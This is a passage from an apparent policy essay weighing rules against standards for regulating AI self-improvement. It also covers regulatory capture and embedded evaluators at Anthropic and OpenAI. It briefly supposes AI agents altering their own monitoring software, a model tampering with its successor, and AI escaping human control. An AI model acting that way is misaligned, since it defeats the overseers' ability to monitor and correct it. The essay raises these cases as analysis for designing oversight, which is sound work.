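Harsher penalties are not a simple remedy. The traditional advice is to double the damages if companies escape liability half the time, but with the numbers above, the right incentive comes from multiplying damages by two-thirds in the first case and four-thirds in the second. If a fixed penalty replaces the damages, it should be $10 million in the first case and $40 million in the second.

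Most executives would consider 20 years in prison worse than losing $40 million. Combining such a sentence with a vague definition of superintelligence would therefore probably keep developers well short of the legal limit and stop much lawful work. A supporter of the Sanders and Casar bill might welcome this, but a legislature that wants companies to stop earlier could set an earlier limit, so that everyone would know what it had decided.

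Legal uncertainty also costs companies money even when it hardly changes their behaviour, because regulators are more likely to object to what they do. In *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov think this is why large corporations lobby for clearer law and will accept less favourable rules to get it. An AI company that asks for a clear rule may therefore be sincere, even if the rule is stricter than it would like.

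### Crude limits that are easy to police

Ease of enforcement can also justify a limit that is cruder than the ideal one. The old laws against selling liquor on Sundays are an example. A Sunday tax would be more precise, because people who badly wanted a bottle could pay extra for it. But shops could record Sunday sales as Saturday ones, and an inspector would have to go through their books to catch them. With a ban, she only has to drive past and see whether the shop is open. Neighbours and rival shops can also report an open shop, but they couldn't tell whether it had paid a tax.

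Suppose an AI regulator will spend up to $5 million on a case, and proving a breach in court costs $2 million. Detecting that a company has exceeded a cap on the percentage of its computing used for research costs another $6 million, because investigators have to work out which jobs on its chips were research. The regulator would never enforce that cap, but it could enforce a ban on training runs above a certain size if such runs were easy to spot. This cruder limit would be better than the cap as long as stopping all those runs was better than permitting them all.

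The example depends entirely on the $6 million. If independent evaluators already have access to the company's computers, detecting a breach of the cap may cost very little, and the cap's precision becomes an advantage again. A crude ban can also be hard to police. A ban on closed loops is simple, but people outside the company can't see whether a person or an agent decided to start a training run. Companies can also find ways around a crude limit. When Mexico restricted its banks' borrowing abroad, the banks borrowed through complex swap contracts instead.

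### Montana's "reasonable and prudent" speed limit

Montana has used both a rule and a standard to limit driving speed. When Congress repealed the national speed limit in late 1995, the state's numerical daytime limit for cars lapsed, and drivers again had to keep to a speed that was reasonable and prudent for the conditions. This standard needed almost no drafting, since Montana had used it until 1974.

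In March 1996 a Montana officer ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving at 85 mph on a dry road in daylight. The officer thought this was too fast for a road with hills and curves, but did not say what speed would have been lawful. The state's attorney general could not give a number either. In *State v. Stanko* (1998), the Montana Supreme Court voted 4–3 to strike down the speed provision as too vague. The majority objected that drivers could not know what the law required and that its meaning depended on the opinions of individual officers, prosecutors and judges. Montana then had no general daytime limit for cars for about five months, until a 75 mph limit on interstates took effect in May 1999.

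The crash figures do not show that either form was safer. About 215 people died on Montana's roads in 1995, the last year of the old limit. The number fell to about 200 in 1996, the first full year of the standard, then rose to about 265 in 1997 before falling to about 237 in 1998 and again in 1999. By 2002, with numerical limits in force, it had risen to about 270. The totals are small enough to vary considerably by chance. They also include deaths at night, when cars still had a numerical limit, and many deaths in crashes that had little to do with speed.

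The legal result is more useful for AI policy. Montana saved effort on drafting but ended up with a law it could not enforce. A federal court would not have to follow *Stanko*, but the US Constitution also requires criminal laws to give fair notice. Prosecutors could expect the same objection if a law made "unsafe" self-improvement punishable by prison. Writing a precise definition at the start may take less effort than replacing a law that a court strikes down in its first important case.

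Licensing laws can run into a similar problem. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) says the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind AI models, though not the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). If a court treated a licence to develop or release a model as a restriction on speech, it might require clear criteria for approval, a prompt decision and a chance to go to court. An agency that could refuse any model it thought too risky would have trouble meeting the requirement for clear criteria.

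### Nuclear tests: 150 kilotons or none

Treaties on nuclear testing have used both a threshold and a total ban. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is still not in force, would ban all nuclear tests.

An explosion above 150 kilotons is impossible to hide, but the two governments had to infer its exact size from seismic waves, and they argued about the result. The rock beneath the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carried these waves better than the rock beneath Nevada, so a Soviet explosion looked bigger than an American one of the same size. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit, while many seismologists thought officials had not allowed enough for the geology. In 1988 each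 country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site. The treaty came into force in 1990, after the two governments agreed on much more intrusive checks.

Supporters of a zero limit on nuclear tests consider it easier to verify because inspectors only have to establish that an explosion was nuclear, not measure its size. North Korea's first test, in 2006, was probably under a kiloton, and monitoring stations detected it easily. Critics reply that a country could still hide a very small test, especially in a large underground cavity, which can weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to about 70. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero limit, but he offered no public proof. The disagreement is partly about whether verification has to catch every breach, which is impossible, or only tests of real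 military value, which may be quite manageable.

A total ban on AI-run training would make a breach easy to prove, because one authentic log of such a run would be enough and nobody would have to calculate its compute. But a small run in an ordinary server room would be very hard to find. A high compute threshold would let inspectors concentrate on large data centres, although they would have to measure how much compute each run used.

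Small hidden breaches probably matter more in AI than in nuclear testing. A country learns relatively little from an explosion too small to detect, but AI researchers routinely try ideas on small models before using them on large ones. A total ban that inspectors could enforce only on large training runs might therefore miss much of the research that makes large models more capable. A threshold would allow that research, so a regulator could at least require companies to report it.

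### How long an American agency takes to write a rule

A rule also takes time to write, and companies can continue the work it would limit in the meantime. Mark and Scher describe the federal procedure, in which the White House may take up to 90 days to review a significant proposal. The agency then publishes the proposal for comment, usually for 30 to 60 days but up to 180 if it is complex. The agency has to respond to the comments and write a final version, which the White House may take another 90 days to review.

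Two full reviews and 60 days for comment add up to 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rule or answer comments. If Anthropic's models kept improving at the pace METR estimated, they would improve as much in that time as they used to in about 15 months.

Reporting duties can take even longer because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires White House approval before an agency puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies. Mark and Scher put the total time at 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268. The Act would apply even if only five companies train frontier models, because federal regulations treat any reporting duty in a generally applicable rule as covering at least ten. The agency might have to repeat much of this process each time it changed its questions to keep up with new training methods.

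An agency can move faster by skipping the comment period for "good cause", such as an emergency. The Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that agencies had published about a third of federal rules without advance notice. But courts read this exception narrowly, and a company that wanted more time would have good reason to challenge its use. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI regulators from most of these procedures. Congress would also have to grant the agency's powers explicitly, since the Supreme Court now expects that for questions of great economic or political importance.

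A standard in a statute avoids some of the delay because an agency can apply it directly to one company. The Supreme Court accepted in 1947 that agencies may develop the law through individual cases as well as general rules. This is an advantage when the technology changes every few months, but the first cases would be slow, and a company that lost one would probably appeal.

California's procedures for adopting regulations are a problem for SB 27's quarterly caps because they take up nearly a whole quarter. The state normally requires 45 days for public comment and gives a separate office 30 working days to review a regulation. The bill would have to exempt the caps from the ordinary procedure or let the Office of Emergency Services adjust the caps by a formula fixed in advance.

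A formula would update a legal limit more quickly, and companies could predict the changes more easily. A 1981 law indexed income tax brackets to inflation, so Congress no longer needs to amend them every time prices rise. A legislature could similarly index a compute threshold so that it falls as training methods become more efficient. But there is no index of AI training efficiency as settled as those for prices, which statisticians have measured for generations. Somebody would have to create one, and AI companies would have most of the data.

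### When AI does the legal work

AI could change all these costs. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect AI systems to take over many of the tasks that regulation requires, such as testing models, writing transparency reports and watching for incidents. The savings could be large. California estimated the initial cost of complying with its consumer privacy law at about $55 billion, and financial companies in the United States and Canada spend an estimated $61 billion a year on complying with rules against financial crime.

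AI lawyers could favour either rules or standards. In the example with the $40 million rule, suppose they reduce the rule's saving in advice from $200,000 to $20,000 per model, and its saving per decided case from $2 million to $500,000. The rule then saves only $70,000 per model, so it would take 571 models to recover the extra drafting cost, or 38 years at 15 models a year. Cheaper advice therefore favours standards. But if AI also cuts the extra drafting cost to $10 million, it would take only 143 models. AI might also help to keep rules up to date, though it would help companies to search them for loopholes too.

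O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that some AI regulations should take effect only once AI can automate compliance cheaply enough, a condition they call an "automatability trigger". The trigger would reduce the danger of regulating too early and help start-ups, which can afford compliance less easily than large companies can. The two generally take opposite sides on how much to regulate AI, so the idea may appeal to people on both sides.

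The trigger suits transparency reports much better than limits on self-improvement. An AI system that can test frontier models thoroughly can also do a good part of frontier research, so the law might take effect only after the conduct it targets had become common. A company would also rely on AI to certify the AI that builds its successor, and if the two systems shared a flaw, the check could miss it. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that regulation can remain costly after automation, and they want regulators to automate their own work too. For self-improvement, it might be wiser to automate the reporting and keep people responsible for the decision to proceed.

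The legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett predict that the choice between rules and standards will disappear. In passages quoted in Eliot's *Robustness and Overcoming Brittleness of AI-Enabled Legal Micro-Directives* (2020), they describe a legislature that states only a goal, such as safe and quick travel, and machines that work out a precise command for every situation. A driver with twelve years of experience might see a limit of 51.2 mph on her dashboard on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m. She would know the law before she acted, as with a rule, and it would fit her circumstances, as with a standard.

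An AI developer could likewise receive an exact list of safeguards before each training run. But the driver's limit is plausible because a machine can learn what makes driving dangerous from records of millions of journeys and crashes. There is no comparable record of AI systems escaping human control. A machine could perhaps predict what the regulator would decide about a new project, which would reduce legal fees, but it would repeat the regulator's mistakes.

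Casey and Niblett also describe a "dystopian" version in which machines enforce these commands directly, for example by switching off a surgeon's equipment when an operation would be negligent. Some people would like a similar mechanism for AI research, such as chips that block large training runs without a licence. Enforcement would cost very little per run. But if the chips blocked a run by mistake, the work would stop before anyone could contest the decision, and a developer that learned to defeat the lock could train its model while the regulator believed the chips were idle.

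## Regulatory capture under fixed rules and under discretion

A well-drafted law that costs little to enforce can still fail if the officials who apply it come to favour the companies they regulate. That is a reason to give officials less discretion, but a company that gets the wording it wants in a rule may never need favourable treatment from the officials who enforce it.

### How a regulator comes to favour an industry

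The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of regulatory capture in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). He argued that industries usually get the regulation they want because they have more reason to try than anyone else. Suppose a decision is worth $100 million to each of five companies and costs 250 million people $4 each. Each company will pay for lobbyists to gain $100 million, but hardly anyone will write a letter to save $4. The companies can therefore win even though the public loses twice as much as they gain.

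Stigler found examples of regulatory capture under both discretion and rules. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, which judged applications from would-be airlines, had not approved a new major carrier since its creation in 1938. Texas and Louisiana favoured the railways with a precise numerical rule. A truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. This limit would benefit the railways even if inspectors enforced it honestly and accurately.

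"The Politics of Government Decision-Making" (Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, 1991) models an agency that investigates a monopoly on behalf of a legislature. The agency sometimes finds evidence that would cost the company money. The agency cannot invent evidence, but it can hide what it finds. The company will therefore offer favours, such as a well-paid job later, in return for silence.

Suppose an inspector discovers that a company's AI agents have been altering their own monitoring software, and reporting it would cost the company $300 million in delays. If each dollar the company spends on favours is worth 10 cents to her, it could offer her up to $30 million in value to stay quiet. The legislature would have to match that to keep her honest, and no civil service pays bonuses that large. The other remedy in the model is to reduce how much money depends on the agency's reports. A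 fixed compute limit does this to some extent because the inspector no longer decides whether an AI model is safe, though she can still keep quiet about a training run that exceeds the limit.

Even without receiving favours, regulators who depend on an industry for information and respect the people in it may come to see things its way. The legal scholar James Kwak called this "cultural capture" in 2014. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. Staff told him that colleagues were too deferential to the banks, and one recalled seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

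An AI regulator would depend even more on the industry, since a few companies have the models, most of the data and many of the experts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends using industry expertise while checking safety claims independently. That is sensible, but the people qualified to check them often come from the same small group of experts.

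### Forty decisions or one

Discretion gives companies more opportunities to press their case. Under SB 27, California's emergency services office would reconsider its compute caps every quarter, and a company that lost in March could try again in June. Suppose the companies have a 5% chance of swaying any single decision. Over ten years, they would have an 87% chance of swaying at least one of the 40 decisions. If the legislature fixed the cap by statute instead, they would have one main opportunity. They would concentrate their efforts on it, so suppose their chance of success was 30%.

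The same invented figures can also support discretion. Companies would get an average of two lenient quarters out of 40 under the agency, but 12 under the statute, because a captured statute would stay lenient for the whole ten years. If a loose cap does gradual damage that people can later repair, the statute is the worse choice. If one lenient quarter could be enough for a permanent loss of control, the agency's 87% chance of allowing at least one matters more, and the statute is better. The comparison slightly favors the agency because it assumes that each quarter is independent of the last. Companies would probably buy chips in reliance on a loosened cap and then argue that tightening it would be unfair.

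A lenient decision is also hard to tell from an honest one. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration left doubt about whether the company had crossed its threshold, so an official who hoped to work at Anthropic and one who did not could both have ruled that it hadn't. By contrast, if the law sets a limit of 10^25 operations and an official ignores a run of 3 × 10^25, anyone with the company's logs can show that the official failed to enforce it. A fixed limit also gives honest officials the kind of shield that Scalia wanted for judges.

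But officials can gradually weaken a ban too. In 1933 Congress barred many American banks from affiliating with companies "engaged principally" in the securities business. In 1987 the Federal Reserve let bank affiliates earn up to 5% of their revenue from restricted securities work. It raised the limit to 10% in 1989 and 25% in 1996, and Congress repealed the ban in 1999. Banks had lobbied hard for these changes, but many economists also thought the ban was out of date, so the episode doesn't prove capture. An AI ban that depended on a phrase like "meaningful human involvement" might be weakened in the same way.

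### Rules that industries helped to write

There is some systematic evidence that industry influences American rules. In "A Bias Towards Business?" (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 with almost 1,700 public comments on the drafts. They found that agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but found no similar shift towards what other groups wanted. Businesses may have sent better-informed comments, in which case some of the changes were improvements, but the pattern suggests that capture can also affect how rules are written.

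A captured rule can also last a long time. In the 1970s American power plants could reduce sulphur pollution by burning cleaner coal from the western states or by fitting scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler describe in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981) how eastern producers of high-sulphur coal became allied with environmentalists. In 1977 Congress required new plants to cut their sulphur emissions by a percentage, whatever coal they burned. Plants then needed scrubbers even with clean coal, so western coal lost much of its advantage. Congress did not drop the percentage requirement until 1990, and until then the eastern producers only had to defend the existing law.

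California's SB 53 became weaker as it went through the legislature. According to the California State Assembly, amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Developers would also send the emergency services office confidential summaries of risk assessments for models they used only internally, instead of publishing the assessments. This last change matters most for self-improvement because it happens inside the company.

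Anthropic supported SB 53, but that does not show that it or any other company asked for these amendments. Legislators often narrow a bill to win the last few votes, or because an objection is right. The amendments' effects are easier to see. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan considers it unclear whether SB 53 covered the Hugging Face attack, and her AB 1 would require developers to report such incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives are at imminent risk. The legislature is trying to fix the rule about a year after passing it, much sooner than with the scrubbers, but only after a well-publicised incident.

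If a legislature proposed a ban on closed-loop AI research, lobbyists would have an obvious exemption to ask for, covering research "under human supervision", the phrase OpenAI uses for its own plans. With that exemption, the ban would still sound strict, but it might stop none of the projects that large developers were planning.

### When two supervisors rate the same bank

The best measurement of how much a decision depends on which official makes it comes from banking. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) compared the ratings that federal and state supervisors gave the same American banks. Both used the same scale, from 1 for the soundest banks to 5 for the weakest, which covers factors including capital, loan quality and management. The law made the two supervisors take turns at intervals fixed in advance, so banks in trouble couldn't choose the more lenient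 one.

Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. According to a 2012 draft, the Federal Reserve made 76% of the downgrades at the state banks it oversaw, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation made 65% at the banks it oversaw. State supervisors also gave more upgrades, which partly offset the federal supervisors' strictness. Under federal supervision, banks reported worse assets and lower returns, and held more capital relative to their risks. Where state supervisors were more lenient than federal ones, banks failed more often and repaid less of the government assistance they had received.

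The 2012 draft by Agarwal and colleagues said that capture by industry could explain some of the differences between state and federal supervisors. Their final article found no support for regulators' self-interest as an explanation, including the hope of a job in the industry. State supervisors gave more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources. The state supervisors' association sent the researchers comments on the draft (CSBS 2012). State supervisors saw a sign of bias in the fact that two of the four researchers worked for Federal Reserve banks, though such a bias would not explain why banks failed more often where supervision was lenient.

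The study is better evidence about discretion than about corruption. Different supervisors applied the same written criteria and reached different results, because they still had to decide whether a bank's management was good. California's officials could be lenient for the same reason as the state bank supervisors, since AI companies matter a great deal to the local economy. A legislature that fears this could copy the rotation and have two teams of evaluators take turns at each company. Quarterly reviews of five companies would produce only 20 ratings a year, which would be enough to detect a large difference between the teams but probably not a small one.

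### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have recently begun to let outside evaluators work on their premises. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had started. Six METR employees work there, using company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require some redactions.

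OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* let the assessors publish their findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* contains the most detailed public terms for any of the four.

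| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| First assessment | Eleven weeks | Six weeks |
| Payment to the evaluator | None | None |
| Company's power over the report | Can redact non-public information | Can request redactions, and bars results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator may say about the limits | Whether the company redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it | Which requests for access the company refused, and how its restrictions affected the findings |

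OpenAI also has to approve the people Transluce sends and decides whether they get any further access they ask for. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, with six people at OpenAI for four months, but their access is also limited in scope. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that chief executive Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI did this voluntarily but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge.

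The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious limit for a law on self-improvement. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, for example if the model tries to tamper with its successor. Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model but can't tell the public what it finds. Its full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, but won't necessarily reach anyone in government.

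In Laffont and Tirole's model, hiding evidence is profitable because hidden evidence looks the same as no evidence. The right to disclose redactions is valuable because it lets an evaluator tell readers that the company removed something. METR used this right in November, when it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still had to take much of its reasoning on trust, but they knew they were doing so.

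Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR lacks independence, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that rules like those for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

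METR's later conduct partly answers this criticism. In November it publicly questioned Anthropic's view that the company's July models had not crossed its early warning threshold. METR also doesn't seem to need Anthropic's money, since it had raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August. But Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. It can't make Anthropic slow down, and Anthropic could decline to invite it back.

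### Evaluators assigned by the state

Under AB 1, the state would assign evaluators, so a company could not pick a lenient one or quietly drop a strict one. The auditors in Representative Khanna's planned federal bill would likewise answer to a public agency.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives some reason to expect this to help. Factories there had chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors regularly reported figures just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. In "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors" (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

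The Gujarat reform depended partly on rechecking pollution readings, which is easy because a second person can test the same chimney. AI evaluators can recheck a compute figure in much the same way, but not a judgement that a model is unlikely to escape human control. Having the state assign evaluators would therefore protect evaluations of fixed limits better than evaluations of "acceptable" risk.

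It would also not create more experts. California could easily end up assigning people from METR or Apollo Research, who would still need the company's cooperation to understand what they saw. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that the state is trying to build up the profession. In September Governor Newsom signed one law setting standards for independent verification organisations and another creating a registry of evaluators.

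Evaluators are an interest group too, though a much poorer one than the AI companies. Stan reports that Khanna told CNBC he had based his bill on talks with safety nonprofits, including METR, and not on what AI executives asked for. That reduces the companies' influence, but a law that puts auditors in every lab creates work for organisations that audit labs. Stigler's theory gives no reason to exempt well-meaning groups from scrutiny.

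### Anthropic's pause commitment

A rule offers little protection if the people it binds can rewrite it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 it removed the commitment to a unilateral pause. In its new policy, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular reports on risk.

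Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. Jared Kaplan told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while its competitors went ahead. This argument is serious, because a promise that made sense when a company expected others to follow may be a bad one if they don't.

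Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, took the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with AI's abilities. He worried that without a definite threshold, danger could build up gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Senators and campaigners who want binding law complain that a company dropped its promise as the time to keep it approached.

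Anthropic faced the same kind of pressure that leads to regulatory capture, though this was not capture in the strict sense because no regulator was involved. Competition made Anthropic lose confidence in its limit, which it had the power to change. A statute would take away that power. It would also apply to Anthropic's American competitors, which would remove much of the reason for changing the limit. But legislators would hear the same argument about China that Anthropic made about its rivals, and they could repeal a ban if the argument convinced them.

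### Whether rules for frontier companies protect them

Critics of AI regulation often say that the leading companies welcome it because it keeps out competitors. This fits Stigler's view that control over who may enter a market is one of the main things industries want from government. Compliance also tends to take up a larger share of a small company's budget. If evaluators and reports cost $5 million a year, that is 5% of the budget of a developer that spends $100 million, and 0.05% for one that spends $10 billion.

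Mowshowitz replies that AB 1 and SB 27 place their meaningful restrictions only on frontier labs, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be at a disadvantage. A start-up below the thresholds would face none of these restrictions. Which companies are at a disadvantage therefore depends on where the thresholds are. SB 53 defines a large frontier developer as one with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell would fall outside that definition but would meet AB 1's test of research spending.

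Some of AB 1's duties would apply to every developer above its compute threshold of 10^25 operations, regardless of how much the developer spends. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of that size on 20,000 chips for 15 days would cost about $14 million, which many start-ups could afford. The argument that the bill does not favor incumbents is therefore strong for the heaviest duties but weaker for the lighter ones.

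SB 27's cap could favour some large companies over others. Suppose one developer has 100,000 chips, uses 30,000 for research and serves customers with the rest. A rival with few customers has 40,000 chips and also uses 30,000 for research. Capping research at 30% of a company's chips would not affect the first company, but the second would have to cut its research to 12,000 chips. A company with a large customer base might therefore lobby for a cap on the share of compute used for research, and a smaller rival for a cap on the total.

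A moratorium on building better models would protect the companies that already have the best ones, because they could keep selling them and no newcomer could overtake them. They would lose the profits from future models, which is probably why they have not asked for a ban, but the leading company would lose less than the one about to pass it.
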